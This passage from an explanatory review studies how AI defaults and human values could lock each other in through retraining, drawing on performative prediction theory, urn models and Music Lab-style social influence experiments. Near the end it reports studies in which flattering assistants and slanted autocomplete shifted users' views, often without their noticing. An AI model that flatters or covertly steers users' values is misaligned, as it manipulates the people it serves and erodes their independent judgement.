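Without the guarantee, the loop may have no stable point at all, as in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples. Applied to frankness, the example describes a society that reacts against the model. If the model is frank at least half the time, everyone writes reassurance, and otherwise everyone writes criticism. A model retrained only on the latest data would alternate between total reassurance and total frankness forever. If it were retrained on all the accumulated data instead, it would settle at being frank about half the time, because each new batch would be a smaller part of the total.

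A stable model is not necessarily the best one either, even when judged only on how well it predicts. In another of their examples, the bias of a coin depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point the forecast is above 50%. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of about 64%, which matches the chance of heads that the forecast itself produces. But a forecast of 75% would have a lower average squared error, because it makes the coin more predictable. By analogy, a developer who optimised for predictable users would have a reason to push them further than retraining alone would.

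Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies within a fixed distance of every best-predicting model, even when there are several stable points. For frankness, this limit rules nothing out when there are several stable points, because that requires ε to be at least 1, and the permitted distance is then at least as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1.

Later theorems deal mostly with whether retraining converges and how hard it is to find a stable point, and less with how many exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that just past the uniqueness threshold, finding a stable point becomes PPAD-hard, which means computer scientists know of no efficient general method and doubt that one exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when no single model is stable, a mixture of models still can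 be. Urn theory is more informative about the number of attractors and the odds of reaching each, although it usually describes the whole society with one number.

Developers can also change the condition by training differently. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a small stable signal, meaning a pattern in the data that does not depend on the model, can overcome strong feedback if developers normalise or regularise the retraining. New writing by people whom no model had influenced could supply such a signal. Regularising means penalising extreme models. A penalty that pulled every new model a third of the way back towards an even split would reduce a slope of 1.4 to about 0.93, leaving one attractor. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that added regularisation can eliminate meaningful equilibria. Someone would also have to decide which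 values count as extreme.

### Several developers at once

A society usually has several competing models, and people who use one company's assistant write text that another company trains on. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend the uniqueness condition to this case. They build a table in which each entry is an upper limit on how far one developer's best model can shift when another developer's model changes by one unit. Their condition for a single equilibrium is that the table's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance passing through the whole network eventually grows or shrinks each round, is less than 1.

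Suppose a one-point change in either of two companies' models shifts that company's next model by 0.6 points and its rival's by 0.3. The spectral radius is 0.9, so retraining leads both companies to a single joint equilibrium. If the effect on the rival is 0.5 instead, the spectral radius is 1.1 and that outcome is no longer guaranteed. Each company could test its own loop, find a feedback of 0.6 and conclude that it was safely below the threshold of 1, even though the two loops together were above it.

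Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which any developer who learns only from local information keeps accumulating errors, whatever training method it uses. These are worst cases, and they do not show that the loop has several equilibria. If the responses in the two-company example were exactly linear, there would be only one equilibrium, and it would be unstable. The loop can have several attractors only if the responses also level off as the shares approach 0 or 1, as the S-shaped curve does.

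### A theorem about false beliefs

A similar threshold appears in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where Qiu and colleagues prove that a society and its AI model can become permanently wrong. In their setup, one AI model and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number, and in each round everyone takes a new, noisy measurement of it. Each user has a private estimate, which is the average of their own measurements, and an aggregate belief, which combines the private estimate with what the AI model reports. The AI model forms its own aggregate belief from those of the users.

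Two numbers describe trust: λ1 is the weight the model gives each user's stated confidence, and λ2 is the weight each user gives the model's. A weight of 0.1 means treating a belief as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence claimed for it.

The loop double-counts each user's beliefs. A user tells the model what she believes, the model includes this in its report, and she then treats the report as independent evidence for her belief. One round trip, from the model to the users and back, multiplies the confidence in circulation by (N − 1)λ1λ2. The aggregate beliefs converge to the true value with certainty if this product is 1 or less, and with probability zero if it is greater. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when the trust weights λ1 and λ2 are both just above 0.1.

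The published theorem makes sense if it is about the aggregate belief, which the proof in the appendix uses to define the error. The theorem is printed with the symbol for the private estimate, but that cannot be what is meant, because the average of a person's own independent measurements approaches the truth no matter what anyone else believes.

The proof also shows how the error becomes permanent. Real evidence grows by one measurement per member per round, while double counting makes confidence grow exponentially. Soon everyone is so confident that new measurements hardly affect them, and the aggregate belief stays near the value the early measurements happened to give. With 100 users and both trust weights at 0.12, the product of the three numbers is 1.44, and the first ten rounds of measurement determine about 84% of the final belief.

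That belief is certain to be wrong, but perhaps only slightly. In the same example, its typical error is only about 4% of that of a single measurement, because even the early rounds average over many people. The greater danger is that the group could not correct itself if, for example, the early measurements shared a bias or the true value later changed.

Like J = 1, this threshold marks the point at which feedback returns more than was put in. But in Mori and Hisakado's model, the feedback amplifies the lead of one option over the other, and above the threshold it drives the share towards one of two particular values. In Qiu and colleagues' model, it amplifies confidence and does not drive belief towards any particular value. Slightly different early measurements would give a slightly different final belief, so the possible outcomes form a continuous range, as in Pólya's plain urn. If someone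 shifted everyone's belief late in the process without reducing their confidence, the belief would stay at the new value instead of returning to the old one. The theorem therefore establishes strong path dependence but does not show that a society has several attractors.

The product also contains N, the number of users. Qiu and colleagues argue in a footnote that a model's popularity alone would not cause lock-in, because people trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. For example, a private talk with five friends may influence someone more than a poll of five million. If the AI model divides a fixed amount of trust among all its users, N drops out of the condition.

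The model fits facts better than values because it assumes there is a true number for everyone to measure. A group can be wrong about the height of a mountain, but it is unclear what it would mean for 20% to be the wrong share of people who prefer frankness. The theorem might still apply to factual beliefs on which values depend, such as whether frank criticism improves people's work. If we treat each conversation as a noisy measurement of what people would prefer after trying both styles for long enough, the theorem might also apply to that preference, and a society could be confidently mistaken about it.

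### How much of the past counts

All past choices count equally in Mori and Hisakado's urn, so the share z changes more slowly as the urn fills. When the urn holds t choices, the next choice moves z by at most 1/(t + 1). But these steps add up without limit, so z never stalls on its way to an attractor.

Convergence can be very slow, though. With J = 0.8 and h = 0, the record has to grow 32-fold before a small average deviation from one half shrinks to half its initial size, and 100,000-fold before it shrinks to a tenth. A model retrained each round on only the latest data would reach a tenth in eleven rounds.

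The same contrast appears when there are two attractors. With J = 2.2 and h = 0.5, a society at 30% frankness is just above the boundary and moves towards the upper attractor. If every piece of feedback stays in the record, the record must grow about 84-fold before z reaches 90%. If each new piece replaces a randomly chosen old one, the same shift takes about four and a half times as many new pieces as the record holds. For a record that starts with ten years of feedback and keeps receiving it at the same rate, the shift takes about 830 years in the first case and 44 in the second.

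A limited memory also lets chance move a society from one attractor to the other. When the record keeps growing, random fluctuations shrink until they can no longer carry the share across the boundary, so a society that has settled near an attractor stays there. With a record of fixed size, the fluctuations never shrink, and an unlikely run of draws eventually carries the share into the other basin. Over a long enough time, the society would visit both attractors repeatedly, and the early accidents would stop mattering.

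How long this takes depends heavily on the size of the record. With J = 1.5 and h = 0, a record of 50 pieces of feedback would typically leave its attractor after roughly 350,000 new pieces, and a record of 100 would take over 200 million. A real training set has millions of pieces, so independent random choices would in practice never move it out of its attractor. Real choices are not independent, though, because a scandal or a new law can affect millions of people in the same week. Such an event is much more likely to move the record out than a run of coincidences.

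Early accidents can also lose their influence if the record of choices grows too slowly. Mori and Hisakado report that if h is above 0 and the number of remembered choices grows only as fast as the logarithm of time, the share always ends at the attractor that h favours.

Real training data probably combine material from long and short periods. Web text accumulates over decades, whereas developers may collect new ratings for each model. If the ratings influence a model's default more than the old text does, values could shift within a few model generations. Old text would slow both a harmful shift and its reversal.

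### What it would take to measure J and h

We cannot infer J and h from a society's present state alone. Suppose a survey finds frankness steady at 7%. Popularity might have no influence, and people might have strong reasons of their own to prefer reassurance, with J = 0 and h = −1.29. Or people might have no independent preference and simply follow each other, with J = 1.5 and h close to 0. The society could have settled at 93% instead only in the second case.

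To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the share of frank feedback that people encounter and record how frank their own feedback is afterwards. They would need at least two levels, because both J and h are unknown. Suppose one group spends several months in a setting where 30% of feedback is frank, and another in a setting where 70% is. If J is 1 and h is 0, the two groups' own feedback should then be about 31% and 69% frank. Results of 35% and 65% would imply J = 0.77 and one attractor. Results of 25% and 75% would imply J = 1.37 and two attractors. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore change the number of attractors implied, and distinguishing J = 0.77 from J = 1 with reasonable confidence would take about 500 people in each group.

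The assignment has to be random. People in blunt workplaces may be blunt because of their work or because blunt people apply for the jobs. If researchers only compared existing workplaces, they would mistake this shared bluntness for influence and overestimate J.

An experiment with people alone would also miss the part of the loop that passes through the model. That part's contribution to the total slope is how much the model's default changes per unit change in the training data, multiplied by how much people's feedback changes per unit change in the default. If one extra point of frankness in the data made the model 1.5 points franker, and each extra point in the model made people's feedback 0.3 points franker, the contribution would be 0.45. People's direct influence on each other would then have to contribute more than 0.55 for the total slope to exceed 1.

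A model's response to its data is easier to measure than people's response to the model. Liu and colleagues' eleven training mixtures show how a model's answers change with its data, though only for survey questions and small models. Measuring people's response requires randomly assigning them to franker or gentler assistants for long enough to change how they write to others. Neither theoretical paper measures this response, since Mori and Hisakado chose their values of J and h to explore the mathematics, and Qiu and colleagues assigned levels of trust to simulated users. Even a good estimate for frankness might not apply to other value questions, because people may copy each other's manners much more readily than their views on, say, abortion.

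## What happens when the same history is run several times with real people?

Estimating J and h is an indirect way to find out whether a society could have turned out differently. With small groups, researchers can find out more directly by running the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from an American website for teenagers.

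Visitors could play any song and, after rating it from one to five stars, download it. The site assigned a fifth of them at random to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", whose members also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody knew that there were other worlds.

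People in the independent group couldn't see each other's choices, so Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in this group. Quality here means only the song's appeal to these particular listeners. The equivalent for frankness would be the share of people who would favour it without knowing what anyone else favoured.

### Eight worlds, eight charts

The researchers ran the experiment twice, both times with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds.

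Their measure of inequality was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that with the grid, the coefficient was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. With the ranked list, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. Popular songs therefore got a larger share of the downloads when people could see what was popular.

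To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues took the difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. They averaged this over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all the songs. Some difference would arise even without social influence, because the average song had only about 20 downloads per world. To estimate how much, they split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured the same difference between the halves. In both versions, the worlds differed more than the halves did, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

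The ranked list made people follow the crowd more closely. With the grid, someone in one of the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time, and a 7% chance of listening to an average one. With the list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. Unpredictability rose by about half, although Salganik and Watts note that this increase just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

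The new layout seems to have had the same effect as a higher J in the urn model, though the songs were the same. (It may not be the only cause, because recruitment had also changed and the second group of visitors had twice the proportion of women.) An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides how much weight to give users' ratings in training. A song's average rank across the eight worlds was still nearly the same in both versions (correlation 0.93). Stronger influence made the winners bigger and the chart in any one world harder to predict, but it did not favour a different kind of song.

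The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' shares of downloads were the hardest to predict, because the same song might dominate one world and do only fairly well in another. Rank was hardest to predict for songs of middling quality.

The effects of some accidents faded. In one world of the first version, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song, and inequality fell sharply. It then rose gradually, ending at a coefficient of 0.33, in line with the other worlds. The degree of inequality was fairly predictable, even though which songs won was not.

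These differences between worlds show path dependence over the length of the experiment, because the worlds had the same songs, similar visitors and the same starting point. They do not show that there was more than one attractor. Runs of Pólya's plain urn, which has no attractors, or Friedman's urn, which has only one, would also differ after any number of draws an experimenter could practically make.

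Salganik and colleagues note that both measures were fairly stable by the end, and infer that more visitors would probably not have changed the results much. But a song's share counts every download since the start, so a late change in what people choose would affect it only slowly. The average difference between worlds can also remain stable while individual songs still rise and fall.

### A second audience

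Teenagers may copy each other more than adults do, so Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who had taken part in an unrelated study or heard about this one online. They were older, more often male and less often American than the earlier participants, and each listened to about twice as many songs. The sample was large enough for an independent group and two worlds.

Inequality in the two worlds was similar to what the teenagers had produced. Unpredictability was lower, and the researchers suspect this is because people who listened to more songs were less likely to overlook a good one. If so, people who regularly try both frank and reassuring assistants would be harder to lock in than people who only use the default.

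The winners changed with the audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds.

Salganik and Watts then tested how much better one could predict the songs' shares in a world than by guessing that every song gets an equal share. Knowing the shares in the independent group from the same audience reduced the error by 16% for the teenagers and 38% for the second audience. Knowing how the songs had done in a world from the other audience reduced the error by 2% when predicting one audience and increased it by 3% when predicting the other. They call these results purely suggestive, and chance is only part of the explanation because the two audiences differed in taste. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that the values one society has reached with its AI models would also be reached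 by another.

### Starting from the wrong order

A stronger test for several attractors is to start the process from opposite starting points and see whether the runs converge. *Leading the Herd astray* (2008) reports a Music Lab experiment of this kind with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular.

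The false ranking was self-fulfilling for most songs, as songs that only seemed popular became popular. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted chart as a whole did not last. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall. This suggests that people who relied on the false ranking found less music they wanted to keep, so the outcome may have been worse as well as different.

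It is less clear what would have happened to the other songs if the experiment had continued. They might have had a second attractor, or they might have been returning to their old positions too slowly to detect. Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) argues for the slow return. He reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that the gaps between popularity and quality had largely closed during the runs, and still seemed to be closing when the runs ended. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an inferior song can be losing ground and still be ahead at the end.

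His condition for lock-in, as in the urn model, is that people choose the inferior option at a rate at least equal to its present share. Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but 95% of the first people happen to choose it. If later people compromise halfway between their own taste and what they see, 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so A's share falls. Once it reaches 75%, only 45% choose A. The share keeps falling toward 15%, the only attractor, even though everyone is strongly influenced by everyone else.

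Van de Rijt applies this condition to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which psychologists often cite as evidence of how easily people conform. Asch asked participants to match the length of a line after several of his confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The participants also answered wrongly 37% of the time. When one person in the group gave the right answer and about seven in eight gave the wrong one, the figure fell to 9%. In both cases participants made the error much less often than the people before them, so it could not have sustained itself in a long line of people.

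He also ran a new experiment in which he made inferior options look popular and let the sequences of choices run longer than in earlier studies. In every trial, the better option eventually took a stable lead. This is good evidence that strong influence on individuals doesn't by itself produce lock-in for a group.

"Better" has a narrow meaning here, though. Van de Rijt calls an option superior if at least half of people would choose it without seeing others' choices, or when the two options are equally popular. A society at z = 0.15 that corrected itself in this sense would return to what its members favoured independently, which might not be wise or good. If years of reassuring answers had changed what people independently favour, the society would have no fixed taste to return to.

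He also limits his argument to cases where popularity does not make an option more valuable, nobody punishes those who choose differently, and the less popular option is just as easy to find. Each of these conditions might fail for frankness. An assistant may get better at the style it has practised most, colleagues may dislike someone who is blunt, and users have to ask for an answer that differs from the default. So his results are a reason to expect self-correction when people only see what others chose, but they are weaker evidence about the whole value feedback loop.

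*The marginal majority effect* (2024) suggests that a group can lock in when a slight majority sways people more than the difference in quality does, and that it corrects itself when the majority sways them less or not at all. For example, suppose 55% of people would favour frankness if frankness and reassurance were equally common. If seeing reassurance slightly ahead lowers that share to 52%, frankness regains the lead, but if it lowers the share to 45%, reassurance stays ahead.

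### Parties that swap sides

Liking a song doesn't commit anyone to a view about how to live. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) studied opinions that are closer to values. Across two experiments, the researchers gave 20 statements on political and cultural questions to 4,581 people, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The questions included whether students should read the great books and whether software could do a lawyer's job. The researchers had picked unfamiliar issues on which neither party had much of an established view.

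Each experiment had ten worlds. In two, people answered without any information about others. In the other eight, they saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with the statement, and each answer updated this information for the next person in the same world.

In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, the two parties did not differ significantly on any issue in the worlds without influence. In the worlds with influence, the gap between the parties was more than twice as large on average, and clear partisan divisions appeared. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, for example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while the reverse was true in four others.

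Which opinions went together also varied from world to world. People who agreed with a statement about foreign tax policy were more likely to agree with seven other statements in some worlds, and less likely to agree with them in others. Someone who lived in only one of these worlds might well have concluded that a deep principle connected the eight opinions.

The first few people to answer mattered a great deal in the worlds with influence. Each of these worlds had about 226 members, and the gap between the parties among the first ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The correlation was weaker in the worlds without influence, though Macy and colleagues give it as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Since 0.43 squared is about 0.18, the smaller number may be the proportion of variance explained, in which case 0.67 should be compared with 0.43.

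Because of van de Rijt's findings, the researchers checked whether the worlds were becoming more alike over time. They compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign of this, though they accept that it might have happened in a longer experiment.

Macy and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Music Lab's to the information people saw. A download count changes a little whenever someone goes against the trend, so each dissenter makes the next one more likely. Macy and colleagues showed people only which party was ahead, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of thirty.

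Lock-in is much easier when people see only which party is ahead, not by how much. Suppose that, left alone, Democrats would be 4 points more likely than Republicans to agree with a statement, but Republicans start out ahead by accident. If seeing a Republican lead makes Republicans 10 points more likely to agree and Democrats 10 points less likely, Republicans will be 16 points ahead among the next people to answer, and their lead will persist. Now suppose people see the exact gap, and it shifts the gap among the next people by half its size. A Republican lead of 16 points then produces a Republican lead of 4, which in turn produces a Democratic lead of 2, so the accidental lead doesn't last.

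The researchers argue that people in ordinary life usually know which side a party is on, but not by how much. No AI model took part in these experiments, but something similar may happen when people use one. Someone who asks an assistant for feedback gets an answer in one of two styles and does not see how evenly the training data were divided between them. If the model nearly always answers in the more common style, users can learn which style is ahead but not how narrow its lead is. Models that exaggerate the majority in their training data would have this effect to some degree.

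The experiment also made party membership unusually prominent. Participants were asked for their opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", and the statements appeared in the leading party's colour. The experiment recorded survey answers, so we do not know whether anybody still held those opinions a week later.

The result is also limited when applied to the share z. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour frankness in one world, and the figures are reversed in another, z is 50% in both, because chance has changed which party favours frankness more but not how common that view is overall. The swaps therefore show that chance can affect which groups hold which values, but not that it can lead a whole society to one set of values instead of another.

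In the second experiment, people competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement in a separate survey. Before predicting, they chose the best explanation for their party's position, and afterward they gave their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to strengthen influence, but influence weakened, and 38% of predictions went against what earlier participants had said. The worlds without influence now predicted the outcome better (correlation 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The researchers think that having to explain a position shifted people's attention from the crowd to the statement itself. If that is right, an assistant that asked users for their own reasons before giving its view might reduce J, though the experiment did not test this.

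### Harder questions, more copying

None of these experiments measured the whole curve q(z), which would show how many attractors there are. Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011) estimated the curve from a quiz in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*. They gave students questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster. In the larger of two experiments, 104 students formed two separate groups of 52, and each group answered 120 questions, one student at a time. Each student answered first alone, and then again after seeing how many earlier students had chosen each answer.

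The first answers, which people gave alone, show how many knew the answer. If those who don't know guess at random, half of them will be right by luck, so if 80% get a question right, 40% don't know the answer. Mori and colleagues could then compare easy questions, where few people had any reason to copy, with hard ones, where nearly everyone had a reason to. They excluded questions that fewer than 45% got right alone, because the wording had probably misled people.

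| Right when answering alone | Estimated share who did not know | Runs that ended with a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 97% | 16 of 43 |
| 55–65% | 79% | 9 of 46 |
| 65–75% | 63% | 2 of 45 |
| 75–85% | 42% | 0 of 33 |
| Over 85% | 2–21% | 0 of 13 |

On easy questions, seeing others' answers helped, and nearly everyone ended up right. On the hardest ones, it could help or hurt. Some of the majorities for a wrong answer in the top row would have occurred anyway, since that row includes questions that slightly more than half of the students got wrong when answering alone. But copying made the majorities, right or wrong, much larger.

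When students did not know the answer, their probability of choosing an option rose along an S-shaped curve with the share of earlier students who had chosen it. In the researchers' fit, if 70% of earlier students had chosen an option, a student who did not know the answer would choose it about 74% of the time. The curve's slope is about 1.45 at its steepest. Mori and Hisakado later chose the tanh function for their urn model because of these results.

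Two attractors require more than a slope above 1 among people who copy, because other people know the answer and don't copy. Mori and colleagues used the measured curve to simulate a million students and found a second attractor only when more than 93.4% did not know the answer. This attractor first appears where about 35% of answers are correct. If nobody knew the answer, the attractors would be at about 18% and 82% correct.

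The simulation suggests that some of the wrong majorities in the table were temporary. On questions that 79% did not know, 9 of 46 runs ended with a wrong majority after 52 students. Because 79% is well below the threshold, all 9 should have reached a correct majority with enough further students. The experiment alone would make these runs look locked in, and so overstate the number of stable outcomes.

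On the hardest questions, the researchers could not tell from the data alone whether the runs were still converging. The variance between runs was shrinking so slowly that halving it would have required about 2,000 times as many students. They acknowledge that the case for two attractors relies heavily on the simulation, and that all their subjects were university students.

Many people answering quiz questions have no relevant knowledge of their own. In *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015), Hino, Irie and colleagues instead gave everyone some private evidence. They asked 307 students to guess which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Each student saw a ball from the chosen urn and how many earlier students had guessed each urn. The ball indicated the right answer with a known probability of 5/9, 6/9, 7/9 or 8/9, depending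 on the question. A typical run had about 60 students.

The researchers compared later students' accuracy in runs where the first student was right and runs where the first student was wrong. They estimated that the difference would eventually disappear if the hints were right 7/9 or 8/9 of the time, but that some of it would be permanent if they were right 5/9 or 6/9 of the time. This too is an extrapolation, from about 60 students to an endless line of them.

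In the simplest theory of such cascades, everyone ignores their own hint and follows the majority once one answer is two ahead. A right first guess instead of a wrong one would then permanently raise later accuracy by 49 percentage points with the weakest hints and 12 with the strongest. Hino and colleagues found no permanent effect with the strongest hints, so people must have trusted their own evidence more than they do in the theory. That agrees with van de Rijt's view that people usually pay too little attention to the crowd for an error to last, but the results for weak hints suggest there are exceptions.

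People's own experience gives them something like a private hint about a value question, although there is no urn to check the answer against. Someone who has had both blunt and gentle teachers has good grounds for preferring one or the other, whatever an assistant does by default. People have much less experience to draw on when a question is new, such as how much to confide in an AI companion. If the quiz and urn results carry over to values, the early defaults of AI models are most likely to have a lasting effect on these new questions.

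## Do AI models shift people's values, and does the shift return to the models?

In the experiments on songs, party labels and quiz questions, people influenced one another without any AI model. For the value feedback loop to occur, a model's default has to change what people think or write, and enough of that change has to reach the training of later models. Researchers have studied the first step much more thoroughly than the second.

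### From the model to the person

The usual starting point is an experiment from the time of GPT-3, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant's opinions affected the opinions in the posts. The writers' answers in a survey afterwards shifted as well, which suggests that they weren't just accepting suggested sentences because it was easier than writing their own.

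Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University tested the same idea on more contentious subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). In two preregistered experiments (ones with plans filed in advance), 2,582 people wrote about a social issue while an assistant offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. The participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the study comes closer to measuring values than most.

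*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that biased autocomplete shifted people's views by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It also reports that views shifted even when people rejected the suggested text, that most people noticed neither the slant nor the change in their views, and that warnings made little difference.

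Half a point is an eighth of that scale's range. Suppose frankness worked the same way, and an assistant that always opened with criticism replaced one that did so half the time. This change of 50 percentage points in the model would make people about 12.5 points franker, or 0.25 points for each point of change in the model. The conversion gives only a very rough idea of the size, because it treats an average attitude as if it were a share of people.

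AI models can influence people who haven't asked for an opinion. Autocomplete suggestions already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media, as Williams-Ceci pointed out in an interview for PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock pages of search results. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Some of the shift may be a change in factual belief, since the summaries dealt partly with harms and benefits to health.

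The closest evidence on frankness and reassurance comes from work on flattering assistants. According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) found that such assistants can make users less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with another person. Users also trusted the flattering assistant more and preferred it. The experience therefore changed how people meant to treat others and which answers they would reward, and both changes could push later models in the same direction. The email study by Naveed and Fain is close to the running example, but it recorded how people revised their own drafts, while the loop depends on how they would later comment on someone else's.

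AI models seem to shift people in whichever direction the model leans. In one experiment in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ChatGPT's descriptions of fictional characters reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or stayed neutral. The reinforcing descriptions strengthened participants' stereotypes and the challenging ones reversed them. This matters because a feedback loop can have two attractors only if the model can shift people in either direction, depending on what it has learned.

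How long the effects last is much less clear. Jakesch and colleagues and Williams-Ceci and colleagues both surveyed people after the writing task. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model or read a message it had written, and immediately rated the issue again. A shift measured then may fade before the person next writes anything that a developer could collect. It could also grow, because people meet the same default repeatedly in ordinary life. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a detailed account of how a biased assistant's new ideas get into people's writing. Such an account might help predict which shifts last, because a shift probably lasts longer in someone who has learned a new argument than in someone who has only been reminded of one side.

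In most of these experiments, researchers also told the models to take a side or to persuade. Commercial assistants usually lean less by default, so their effect in a single conversation is probably smaller.

A model can shift people's values without harming them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing such shifts with those in deliberative polls, in which members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it with each other. Its participants exchanged two to ten messages with a randomly chosen model about proposals from earlier polls. A model's influence is easier to defend if it moves people in the same direction as informed discussion does, though someone could reasonably object to using the result of group discussion as the standard.

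### From the person back to the model

Developers can learn from users' conversations, from their ratings of answers, and from public text that people wrote under a model's influence. They disclose some information about their use of conversations. Since 2023 OpenAI has let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training, and in August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer products to choose whether it could train on theirs. But researchers outside the companies still have to guess whether a given conversation was used, at which stage of training, and with how much weight. When Qiu and colleagues analysed a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, they acknowledged that OpenAI may not have trained on them, and assumed that the collection resembled the conversations it did use.

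Ratings are a more direct route back to the models. If flattery makes people prefer flattery, as Cheng and colleagues found, their ratings will pass some of that preference to the models, though *Value Drifts* suggests the effect will be small.

Public text may be the route back to the models that requires the least change in people. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned each opinion into a paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their view. The participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Indifference doesn't explain this well, because they felt fairly strongly about the subjects, with a median confidence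 of 74 out of 100.

A model can therefore put its own emphasis into the public record under a person's name, even if that person's opinion doesn't change. In the earlier example, a model that always answered in the more common style could keep reassurance ahead once more than a sixth of new feedback copied it. If people left 77% of a model's drafts untouched, assistants would have to draft only about 22% of all feedback to reach that share. This comparison overstates the model's influence, because the participants had told it their view beforehand and its paragraphs presumably followed that view to a large extent.

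There are traces of models' influence outside the laboratory too. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies which found that words typical of language models have spread in academic writing and in podcasts. The spread in podcasts is harder to explain as copying, because people don't usually paste a model's draft into a conversation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also warn that picking up a model's vocabulary is different from letting it make a decision, and it is certainly different from adopting its values.

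It is well established that a model's answers follow its training data, and Liu and colleagues' eleven mixtures are a good demonstration. But nobody has published an estimate of how much the new training data differ from what people would have produced if the previous model had behaved differently.

### One pass round the loop

The best experiment on influence in both directions between people and AI models concerns how people see faces. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, yet people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias.

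The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of people first judged the faces without the network and showed almost no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next trials, they answered each set, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They learned the network's bias over these trials. Their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last.

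A bias of 3.1 points among people became 15.3 points in the network, which then shifted other people by 6.4 points. Each point of bias in the first group therefore led to a shift of about two points in the second, which is above the threshold of 1. This estimate is imprecise, though, because the first group's bias could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 6 points, and the true ratio could be below 1.

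When people replaced the network, the amplification disappeared. A second group who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the first group. People who then saw the second group's answers did not become more biased.

The network was more influential because it gave more biased answers and people deferred to it more. They changed their answer 33% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. Much of this difference was due to the label, since people changed their answer 32% of the time when they believed that another person's answers came from an AI system.

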